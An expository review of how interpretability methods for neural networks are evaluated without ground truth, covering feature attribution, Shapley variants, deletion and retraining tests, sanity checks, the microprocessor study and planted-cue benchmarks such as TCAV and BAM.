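# Interpretability Methods and the Missing Ground Truth: From Early Complaints to Synthetic Benchmarks

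## What would it mean to check an explanation against the correct answer?

Interpretability is the part of machine learning research that tries to explain why a trained neural network gives its outputs and what happens inside the network along the way. Some methods highlight the pixels that led a network to classify a picture as a bird, while others look for the concepts a language model represents as it processes a sentence, or for the components behind a particular skill. Checking the results is much harder than producing them. Nobody knows the correct explanation, which researchers call the ground truth, for a natural model, meaning a network trained in the ordinary way, so there is nothing to compare a method's result with. Some researchers were complaining about this before 2019, and later ones tried to work around it by planting a known answer in the data or in the network.

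### Inside a trained network

A neural network is a calculation with a great many adjustable numbers in it. The input is itself a list of numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel in a picture. In the simple kind of network that Harbecke (2021) describes in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, the list passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies it by a table of weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function to every entry. Three such steps in a row compute

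ŷ = σ₃(W₃ σ₂(W₂ σ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃),

where x is the input, each W is a table of weights, each b is a list of biases and each σ is a non-linear function. The output ŷ is usually a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer.

Training sets a network's weights and biases. A program repeatedly runs the network on labelled examples, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. People choose the procedure and the data, but nobody designs the resulting values. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

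A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Anyone with a copy of the network can print all the weights and activations and repeat the whole calculation, but they would still lack a description of it that a human can follow.

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares the residual stream to a shared memory, because each component reads from it and adds its own result to it. The two main kinds of component are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process the information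 at each position. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the query-key part of an attention head can match the new "Aunt" with the old one and so find the word that came after it. The output-value part then copies information about "Sally" to the current position. At the end, the model converts the residual stream into a score for every possible next token, and "Sally" gets a high score.

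### What the methods are supposed to deliver

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) formalises a common way to compute these scores, which is to alter one part of the input and measure how the output changes. The score of part j is f(x) − f(x without j). If greying out the beak in an image lowers the probability of "bird" from 0.9 to 0.3, the beak gets a score of 0.6. This score measures the beak's effect on the output but doesn't show how the network processes the beak internally.

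Other methods look for features in the internal sense, meaning properties of the input that the network represents. Researchers often assume that these features are directions in the network's activations. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated properties. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. To separate them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few learned directions taken from a large set. Each learned unit, or latent, is meant to correspond to one feature, such as "basketball". Barez and colleagues caution that many features extracted this way may be illusory or play no causal part in what the model does.

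A circuit is the set of components and connections in a network that carries out a particular computation. For example, the heads that complete "Aunt Sally" form a circuit. Circuit discovery methods search for circuits automatically. Their output amounts to a claim that the selected components perform the computation and the rest can be ignored, which is a stronger claim than an attribution score and harder to confirm.

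### Why labels do not help

Testing an image classifier is easy compared with checking an explanation. The most widely used version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by people, has 1,000 categories and 50,000 validation images, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023). If a network gets 5,000 of the 50,000 wrong, its error rate is 10 per cent. A few labels may be debatable, but they all existed before the network was trained, and they can be used to test other networks too.

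An explanation can't be checked against a fixed answer key because, as Harbecke argues, the correct explanation depends on the model. Two networks may both correctly classify a photograph as a car, one because of the bodywork and the other because of the highway in the background. Their correct explanations differ even though the label is the same, so each new network would need its own answer key. Experts can't supply one by marking the important pixels, because they mark what makes the object a car without examining the network.

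Intuition is not a reliable test of whether an explanation is correct. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) separates the plausibility of an explanation from its correctness, since people may reject an explanation as wrong even when it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. Suppose a heat map highlights the highway in an image. Either the method has failed, or it has correctly shown that the network relies on the highway when it shouldn't. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that nobody can tell these two cases apart by looking at the picture.

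### Three meanings of ground truth, and a copied column

"Ground truth" can refer to three different facts: how the labels in the data were produced, which inputs the trained model's output depends on, and what mechanism inside the model turns those inputs into the output. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the origin of the labels from the behaviour of the model, and argue that an explanation should describe the model even where it relies on a spurious correlation. A very small example is enough to show how the three facts differ.

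Suppose a table has two columns, x₁ and x₂, where x₁ is 0 or 1 equally often and x₂ is an exact copy of it. The label is x₁, but a model trained on this table ends up computing f(x₁, x₂) = x₂. Because the columns never differ, this model is just as accurate as one that uses x₁, both in training and on any test set from the same source.

If an attribution method reports that x₁ is the important input, it is right about the data, because the labels came from x₁. It is wrong about the model, whose output never changes when x₁ alone changes. To see the error, we have to test the model on a row that never appears in the data, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, for which it outputs 0.

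Careful methods can fall into this trap too. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used the same construction with the columns swapped to show that two versions of a popular technique disagree. The technique borrows the Shapley value from game theory. It starts from the model's average output, reveals the inputs one at a time, and credits each input with the change in the expected output when its value becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which this could happen. The versions differ in how they treat the inputs that are still hidden. One conditions on the known values, so that knowing x₁ also gives away x₂. The other forces the known values and lets the hidden inputs vary as they usually do. For the model that reads only x₂, and a row in which both columns are 1, the expected outputs are these:

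| Known inputs | Expected output when conditioning | Expected output when forcing |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1/2 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With conditioning, x₁ adds 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its credit is the average, 1/4, and x₂ gets the same. With forcing, x₁ adds nothing in either order, so its credit is 0 and x₂ gets the full 1/2.

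Janzing and colleagues conclude that forcing is the right choice and that conditioning mixes up association with causation. One objection, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces to work on risk management, is that forcing evaluates the model at points that never occur in real data and can produce implausibly large scores when inputs are strongly correlated. This is a fair worry about a complicated model, which may behave erratically on impossible inputs. In the copied-column case, though, only an impossible row can reveal which column the model reads.

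Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that both versions are legitimate answers to different questions, and they give a similar example from real data. They trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, although it was available. The conditioning version still gave it credit, because it correlates with inputs that the model does use.

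The answer a person needs depends on their purpose. Somebody refused a loan wants to know about the bank's model. When Chen and colleagues let hypothetical loan applicants reset their highest-ranked features to the average, the predicted risk of default fell much faster with the forcing version's ranking. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response wants to know about the world and hardly cares about the particular model. The team took real gene measurements and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditioning version recovered more of the 40. A benchmark that scores methods against how the labels were generated would therefore favour the conditioning version, while one that scores them against what the model depends on would favour the forcing version, even though both versions were calculated correctly.

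We can know that the model depends on x₂ and still not know how it computes its output. Suppose two networks both output x₂. In the first, a single internal unit carries the value. In the second, two units each carry half of it, and the last layer adds the halves. The outputs agree on every input, including inputs that cannot occur in the data, so no experiment on the inputs can distinguish the networks. Ablating an internal unit can distinguish them. When x₂ is 1, setting one of these units to zero lowers the output to 0 in the first network and to 1/2 in the second. A circuit discovery method that returned one unit would find the whole circuit in the first network but only half of it in the second.

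Trained networks also differ in this way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examines networks that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Some use the "Clock" algorithm, which represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. Others use the qualitatively different "Pizza" algorithm, often running several imperfect copies of it in parallel. The labels are the same for all of these networks, and the answer always depends on both numbers. How different the mechanisms are is debatable, since *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, despite their low-level differences, Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Whether they count as one mechanism or two depends on how detailed the description is.

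### The regress

Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, sees a contradiction in establishing the ground truth for a black-box model and then grading explanation methods against it. If somebody could extract the true importance of every input from the model, it would not be a black box, and the method under test would be unnecessary. Mucsányi and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem. They add that the network's own weights are a perfectly faithful account of what it computes, but offering the system as its own explanation defeats the purpose of having one.

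The argument correctly rules out an answer key for natural models, but particular claims about them can still be tested, since checking a proposed answer can be far easier than finding one. In the copied-column model, a single unusual row was enough to refute "x₁ is important" without a full explanation of the model. Real networks rarely allow such a clean test. For example, removing a feature from a natural photograph means putting something else in its place, and the replacement may itself affect the prediction. Passing a test also shows only that an explanation is free of the errors that test can detect.

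Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description. The developers do not know what the activation encodes, so they cannot check the description directly and instead judge it by the quality of the reconstruction. Some descriptions make false claims about the text the model was processing, such as mentioning phrases that never occurred in it. These errors are easy to catch by comparing the description with the text. Anthropic acknowledges that the same kind of error could affect statements about the model's internal reasoning, which are harder to verify.

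The correct answers therefore have to come from somewhere other than the models people want explained. One source is a model simple enough to read, such as logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Each input's contribution to the sum is its weight times its value. Akhavan Rahnama considers this the most defensible basis for grading attribution methods, but concedes that a method that succeeds there may not succeed on a black box. Researchers can also write the rule that generates the data, which tells them how the labels were produced but not how a trained model predicts them. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) cites experiments in which deep networks did not necessarily use the important features encoded in synthetic data, the same problem as with the copied column. For circuits and internal features, the answer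 has to lie inside the network, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls for a wider suite of networks with known explanations. Researchers have to build those networks or constrain their training, and the more tightly they fix the mechanism, the less reason there is to assume that the result resembles a network that learned its own mechanism.

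## Who said before 2019 that the correct answer was missing, and what did they try instead?

By 2015 researchers had several ways to turn an image classifier's decision into a heatmap, a picture in which each pixel's colour shows its score for the decision. They mostly judged the results by eye. Samek, Binder and colleagues asked how to measure a heatmap's quality objectively in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), and wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had raised the question before.

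Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, three researchers at Google, reported in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) that they could think of no empirical test that separated three sources of error: the altered data, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method. Suppose a method gives its highest scores to the branch under a bird, and greying out the branch lowers the probability of "bird" from 0.9 to 0.4. The network may rely on branches, in which case the model is at fault. Or it may ignore branches but respond strangely to a large grey patch because its training images contained nothing like it, in which case the method is wrong. The probability drops by 0.5 either way, so the drop doesn't show which explanation is correct.

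*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) made the broader complaint that the word "interpretability" had no agreed meaning. It also discussed European rules that would give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Lipton called it an open question how anyone could prove such an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing", and warned that developers who tune explanations to please people may end up with plausible but misleading ones. One system he discussed learned to produce explanations by imitating those of human players. He used "ground truth" for the players' explanations, rather than for a known correct account of the system's decisions, and added that the imitations may not faithfully describe those decisions.

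Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, found little consensus on how to evaluate interpretability and said that existing practice relied largely on "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed matching the evaluation to the claim. To test a method meant to help doctors, researchers should have doctors make diagnoses with it. For more general claims, ordinary people can do simplified tasks. Where experiments with people are impractical, researchers can score a formal stand-in for quality, such as how few inputs a model uses.

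None of this compares an explanation with a correct one. In the closest task, people see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, which the experimenter can check. But in the copied-column case, a person who believes that x₁ decides the output will predict every row of the table correctly, even though the model reads only x₂.

The definition of interpretability remained the main subject for some time. *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (2017), from the following year's workshop, defined it relative to a target model, which may or may not be human. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes Lipton, as well as Doshi-Velez and Kim, as responding to a lack of consensus and rigour in the field's definitions, aims and practices.

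People who built or compared attribution methods made the narrower complaint that there was no correct answer to check against. The November 2019 revision of *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) states that "there is no ground truth", for the same reason that Akhavan Rahnama later gave about black boxes. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, July 2019) gives a different reason, that explanations are subjective and serve very different situations.

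### Deleting the important pixels

Samek and colleagues proposed to damage the image and watch the classifier. Their procedure ranks the regions of an image by heatmap score, replaces the top region with random noise, then the next, and so on, and records the classifier's score f after each step. If the ranking is good, f should fall early. They summarise the fall as the area over the curve:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × ⟨ Σₖ ( f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ) ⟩, with k running from 0 to L.

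Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the intact image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, L is the total number of replacements, and the angle brackets stand for an average over all images. Each region measured 9 by 9 pixels, or 0.157 per cent of the image. The team replaced 100 regions in each of 5,040 images from three collections, and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of the noise.

They compared three kinds of heatmap. Sensitivity analysis uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed very slightly. Deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) both pass the output backwards through the layers, and LRP makes the pixel scores add up to the output. LRP ranked first and deconvolution second on all three collections. Most of them had also developed LRP, but they argued that the test did not favour it, because replacing regions with noise is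 unrelated to LRP's rule for dividing up the output.

One of their results points to a weakness in the procedure. With the same classifier, sensitivity heatmaps did worse than a random ordering of the regions on the SUN397 image collection but better than random on MIT Places, at least for the early replacements. Samek and colleagues explain that the classifier was trained on MIT Places, so the SUN397 images were unlike its training data and its gradients there were unreliable. But patches of noise make any image unlike the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the score may drop for that reason alone.

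Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. They used ResNet-50, a common image classifier that got 76.68 per cent of ImageNet's test images right. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. When they trained new networks on images damaged in the same way, accuracy was 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed to classify the images had therefore survived, and most of the original drop occurred because the damaged images were unlike those the first network was trained on.

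### Retraining after the deletion

Hooker and colleagues turned this observation into a test called Remove and Retrain, or ROAR. For each attribution method, they ranked the pixels in every training and test image and replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the average colour. They then trained five networks from scratch on each altered training set. If the method had found the important pixels, these networks should be less accurate than networks trained on images with random pixels replaced. Testing 18 methods on three collections of photographs required 540 altered datasets, counting training and test sets separately.

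Three popular methods did no better than random choice, and mostly did worse. These were the plain gradient, integrated gradients (the method Sundararajan and colleagues had proposed) and guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network. They also did no better than an edge filter, which does not use the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both compute scores for 15 noisy copies of an image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of those scores and VarGrad takes their variance. Plain averaging, as in the original SmoothGrad, did not help.

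Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar images, but as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the network they test is no longer the one the scores were meant to explain. They reply that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. If it doesn't drop, the inputs may have been useless, or others may carry the same information. In the second case, accuracy should fall sharply once the last of the redundant inputs is gone, which is why they delete at several levels. Before that point the test can mislead, as the copied-column model shows. If we delete x₂ and retrain, the new model uses x₁ and is just as accurate, so x₂ appears unimportant even though it was the only column the original model used.

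To check ROAR, Hooker and colleagues used artificial data in which they knew which inputs were informative. They generated examples with 16 inputs, only 4 of which carried information about the label, and trained a linear model on them. Then they ranked the inputs in exactly the wrong order, with the 12 uninformative ones on top. When they deleted inputs in this order without retraining the model, accuracy soon fell, as if the ranking were good. When they retrained it, as ROAR does, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative inputs, 75 per cent of the total, were gone. They took this to show that ROAR had worked and that deletion without retraining had failed.

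That conclusion depends on which ground truth we mean. Their recipe for the data adds one shared random disturbance to all the inputs, in fixed proportions, and a linear model can use uninformative inputs to cancel the disturbance in the informative ones. In a smaller example, let z decide the label, let η be a random disturbance, and let the inputs be x₁ = z + η, x₂ = η and x₃ = 2z + η. Suppose the trained model computes x₁ − x₂, which is exactly z. Although x₂ alone contains no information about the label, deleting it leaves the model with z + η and causes errors. A retrained model can compute x₃ − x₁, which is also z, so it loses no accuracy. ROAR would therefore rate x₂ as unimportant, which is correct for the data. Simple deletion would rate it as important, and that is correct for the original model. Some of the early loss of accuracy in the 16-input experiment therefore reflects the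 model's real dependence on uninformative inputs.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a further problem with ROAR, a persistent bias towards blurry attributions. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others scattered their deletions across the image. The bias may therefore explain part of the two methods' advantage.

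### Boxes drawn by people

Another test, which requires no deletion, uses the boxes that people have drawn around the objects in many photographs. A researcher calculates how much of a heatmap's total score falls inside the box. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to this test with a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, in which integrated gradients highlighted part of the leaf as well as the insect. The box test would count the leaf as a mistake whether or not the network used it.

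Samek and colleagues had made a similar point with a handwritten 3. A heatmap that covers the whole digit matches its outline but doesn't explain why the classifier chose 3 over 8. Part of the evidence for a 3 is the missing stroke on the left, where there is no ink to highlight.

### Axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues gave up on empirical tests and asked what properties any attribution method should have. They always compare the input x with a baseline x′ that represents the absence of a signal, such as a black image. Their sensitivity axiom requires a non-zero score for a feature if x and x′ differ only in that feature and the network's outputs for them differ.

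The plain gradient violates this axiom even in a network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output has risen by 1, and only x can be responsible. But the curve is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is zero and x gets no credit.

Integrated gradients fixes this by moving in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adding up the gradients along the way. The score of feature i is

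IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is 1/2 and the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1. This equals the rise in the output. The scores from integrated gradients always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, which follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus.

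Completeness alone does not identify the right scores. If the output rises by 1 and there are two inputs, then (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2) all have the correct total. Further axioms narrow the choice, and Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. But they concede that averaging over several paths gives another method that satisfies the same axioms and can assign different scores. The scores also depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so those pixels get no credit even if the network recognises a crow by its black feathers.

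A second axiom, implementation invariance, requires identical attributions for any two networks that give the same output on every input. LRP violates it. The axiom suits the question of which inputs the output depends on, but it rules out any answer about mechanism. Two networks with the same outputs must receive the same attributions even if one carries x₂ in a single unit and the other splits it between two. Sundararajan and colleagues say that the axioms exclude errors of the method, leaving those of the data and the network. They also acknowledge that attribution does not reveal the logic the network uses.

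In one application, they could confirm what an attribution suggested. They applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, and several atoms got identical scores despite having different neighbours. When they examined the architecture, they found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so all atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed identically. They could check this because people had designed the architecture, which left a record of how it worked that learned weights don't have.

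### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a much less demanding test. If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when the learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, with random numbers in 17 stages, working back from the output towards the input. At each stage they compared the new heatmaps with the originals. They also trained smaller networks on shuffled labels, which these networks could only memorise, and compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

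The plain gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to produce a coarse map. Guided backpropagation failed because its heatmaps stayed almost the same no matter how many weights were random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps, also failed. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without any trained model, produces strikingly similar pictures. Someone who sees a bird's outline in a heatmap may take it as evidence that the network has found the bird.

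With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after several stages of randomization because the method multiplies by the pixel values. But the scores lost their original pattern of positive and negative values almost as soon as the top layers were random. The heatmap therefore looks much less changed when we compare only the size of the scores and ignore their signs.

Adebayo and colleagues present their tests as a way to rule out methods for particular tasks. Passing them proves very little, because even a program that coloured pixels at random, using the network's weights as the seed, would pass. Its picture would change whenever the weights changed.

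Failing a sanity check may also be less conclusive than it looks. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the paper repeated the check with images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. The paper also notes that in general we don't know the "correct" saliency maps.

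Three of the methods faced the sensitivity axiom, ROAR and the weight test, and no two of these checks agree about them:

| Method | Sensitivity axiom (Sundararajan and colleagues) | ROAR (Hooker and colleagues) | Random weights (Adebayo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | violates it | no better than random | passes |
| Guided backpropagation | violates it | no better than random | fails |
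| Integrated gradients | satisfies it | no better than random | mixed |

The checks disagree without contradicting each other, since each looks for something different. But none of them shows a practitioner whether a particular heatmap is correct.

### A chip with no secrets

Neuroscientists have a similar problem, because nobody understands the brain well enough to check their methods' results. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried those methods on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely. It was used in early home computers, and a near-identical version ran the Atari Video Game System. Hobbyists and engineers had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulation to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated the transistors as neurons,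 and the start-up of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three kinds of behaviour.

Jonas and Kording began with lesioning, the practice of destroying part of a brain to see which abilities disappear. They forced one transistor at a time to stay switched on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, 1,560 were necessary for all three games, and 186 were necessary for exactly one. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and have no special connection with any game, so Jonas and Kording call the finding of Donkey Kong transistors "grossly misleading". Ablation in a neural network is the same kind of experiment, and it too can produce correct measurements that are misinterpreted in this way.

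Recordings of the working chip were equally easy to misread. Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as neurons in the visual system respond to light, but none of the five examined closely was directly involved in setting that brightness. Average activity in regions of the chip also showed rhythms like those of a brain. Researchers might take such rhythms in a brain for a sign of communication between regions, but in the chip they were a by-product of the computation.

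Other methods came closer to the truth. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into types that partly matched real differences in how the chip used them, although physically there was only one type. Compressing the activity of all the transistors into a few underlying signals recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but knowing about them does little to explain how the processor handles information. Jonas and Kording also tried Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, influence the accumulator, where results collect, but it missed the influence in the opposite direction while the chip was running Pitfall.

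Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods find structure in the data but don't reveal the hierarchy that an engineering student learns, in which transistors make up gates, gates make up adders, and adders serve a cycle of reading and executing instructions. They proposed that scientists should first validate their methods on complex artificial systems with a known ground truth. They accept that a brain is not a processor and that generalising from one to the other requires caution. They also admit that starting up three games uses only a small part of what the chip can do, and that lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Still, they see little reason to expect the methods to do better on a brain, which is far more complicated.

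Even with complete knowledge of the chip, Jonas and Kording could not mark every result right or wrong. Granger causality produces arrows between regions, and an engineer can check each arrow against the design. There is no such list of correct rhythms or brightness curves, so they judged those results by their own view of what counts as understanding. To score a method, researchers need a known answer in the same form as the method's output, such as a set of pixels for a heatmap or a set of components for a circuit.

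## How were the first tests with a planted answer built, and what did they show?

For feature attribution, the known answer can be a list of the inputs a model uses, which is easiest to get from a model simple enough to read. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) used such models to test LIME, the attribution method it introduced. To explain a model's classification of a product review, LIME makes thousands of copies of the review with some words deleted and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum of a few words to the outputs, giving more influence to the copies most like the original. The weights are the words' attribution scores.

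The team trained logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs so that no prediction used more than ten words. Each attribution method could name up to ten words per review. LIME found over 90 per cent of the words the models used. A method that deleted one word at a time did poorly on the decision trees, because a single deletion often left a tree's output unchanged. The score measures only how many of the words a method found, not whether it gave them the right weights.

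In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial words to the data. Each word appeared in 10 per cent of one class and 20 per cent of the other in the training and validation reviews, so it helped a model predict the class. In the test reviews it appeared in 10 per cent of both classes and no longer helped. They then trained pairs of random forests (collections of decision trees) whose accuracy was almost equal on the validation reviews but differed by at least five percentage points on the test reviews. A simulated user who distrusted the artificial words picked the forest with the higher test accuracy more often with LIME's explanations than with those of the word-deleting method. This is useful evidence for LIME, but the experiment did not establish which forest relied on which artificial word.

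### Photographs with captions

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, did check what their networks relied on. Their method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), scores whole concepts instead of pixels. For the concept "stripes", it trains a linear classifier to separate one layer's activations for striped pictures from those for random pictures. The classifier gives a direction in that layer's activations. The score of "stripes" for the class "zebra" is the fraction of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's output for "zebra".

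To test TCAV, Kim et al. wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different amount of noise in the captions. Without noise, every picture of a cab carried the word "cab". At a noise level of 0.3, a random word replaced the correct one in 30 per cent of the pictures. They then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have learned to use the picture.

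For cucumbers, the networks' accuracy on images without captions rose with the noise level, and so did TCAV's score for the picture. For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption at every noise level, even when the caption was always right. A network can therefore rely mainly on something else even when a planted cue predicts the label perfectly. Anyone who had assumed the caption was the correct answer would have marked accurate explanations of the cab networks as wrong.

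Kim and colleagues also showed heatmaps from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad to 50 people recruited online, who rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Their ratings correctly identified the more important of the two only 52 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. They were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

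The paper rightly calls its ground truth "approximated". High accuracy without captions shows that the network can manage with the picture alone, but a caption may still influence the output when there is one.

### Objects pasted into scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) used a similar idea to build a larger benchmark called BAM. They cut ten kinds of object, such as dogs, birds and backpacks, out of one collection of photographs and pasted them into ten kinds of scene from another, such as bedrooms, corn fields and bamboo forests. Each object measured between a third and a half of the scene, and they placed it at random. They left out scenes that already contained one of the ten kinds of object. They made 1,000 images for each of the 100 combinations, or 100,000 in total, each with an object label and a scene label.

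They could therefore train two networks on the same images, one to name the object and the other to name the scene. To verify that the networks relied on different parts of the image, they removed either the objects or the scenes and measured accuracy again:

| Test images | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in scenes | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scenes without objects | 9.7% | 95.5% |
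| Objects on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |

With ten classes, an accuracy of just under 10 per cent is no better than guessing. This check also avoids a problem with the deletion tests, where a patch of noise or grey may confuse the network. Removing a pasted object restores the original photograph, so the object classifier's failure cannot be explained by a strange-looking image.

Yang and Kim claim only relative importance, meaning that the objects matter more to the object classifier than to the scene classifier. The scene classifier's accuracy rose by 1.5 points without the objects, so they had some effect on it, if only by hiding part of the scene. Comparing networks is also fairer to methods whose scores run on different scales, and it catches a method that gives every pixel a score of zero.

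They used three metrics, all aimed at false positives, or high scores for things that matter little. The model contrast score is

MCS = G(object classifier) − G(scene classifier),

where G is the average attribution score of the object's pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. A good method should produce a large difference. The input dependence rate uses only the scene classifier. It is the percentage of images in which the object's pixels get a lower average score than the piece of scenery they cover gets when the object is absent. For the input independence rate, Yang and Kim took a picture of a dog and adjusted its pixels until adding it to an image left the network's outputs almost unchanged. The rate is the percentage of images in which adding this dog changes the average score of its region by less than 10 per cent.

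No single metric is enough. A program that returned the same heatmap for every image and every network would get a perfect input independence rate but a model contrast score of zero.

TCAV had the highest model contrast score, closely followed by GradCAM. The other two metrics don't apply to TCAV, which scores whole classes rather than single images. GradCAM and the plain gradient did best on those two metrics. The remaining methods gave much higher scores to the ineffective dog in over 80 per cent of the images. Integrated gradients did this too, probably because it multiplies by the pixel values and so responds to anything conspicuous. Guided backpropagation drew the outline of a dog almost regardless of how much the dog affected the network's prediction.

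The plain gradient's good result is compatible with its result in ROAR, the retraining test in which it did no better than random. A method can avoid highlighting an irrelevant dog without finding the useful pixels, and the plain gradient's model contrast score was low.

Yang and Kim also tried to vary importance by degrees. They trained ten scene classifiers, the first on images in which one of ten scene classes had dogs, the second on images in which two did, and so on up to all ten. Bamboo forests always had a dog. When no other class did, the dog identified a bamboo forest perfectly, yet removing it lowered the accuracy for bamboo forests only from 97 to 78 per cent, because the network could usually recognise the forest without it. Yang and Kim report that the drop generally shrank as the dog became more common, but the published figures look more like a single step. The drop was between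 14 and 21 points when up to six classes had dogs, and close to zero when seven or more did. The benchmark therefore distinguishes a dog that matters from one that doesn't, but offers less support for ranking degrees of importance in between.

### Forcing the network to use the cue

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) made the main objection to these designs, that a network may rely on something other than the planted cue even if the cue predicts the label perfectly. Their evidence came from a benchmark of dog and bird images that Adebayo and others published in 2020. Each animal always had its own kind of background, and Adebayo and others took the background to be the correct answer because a network could classify the images from it alone. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network on these images, it was highly accurate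 on the backgrounds alone, but also on the animals alone.

They also directed the objection at BAM, where it is weaker. Yang and Kim showed that the object classifier failed without the objects, so they did not have to assume that it used them. The objection does apply to the bamboo forests, where the dog and the scenery both predict the label. The accuracy check shows that the network used the dog to some extent, but not how to divide the credit between the dog and the scenery.

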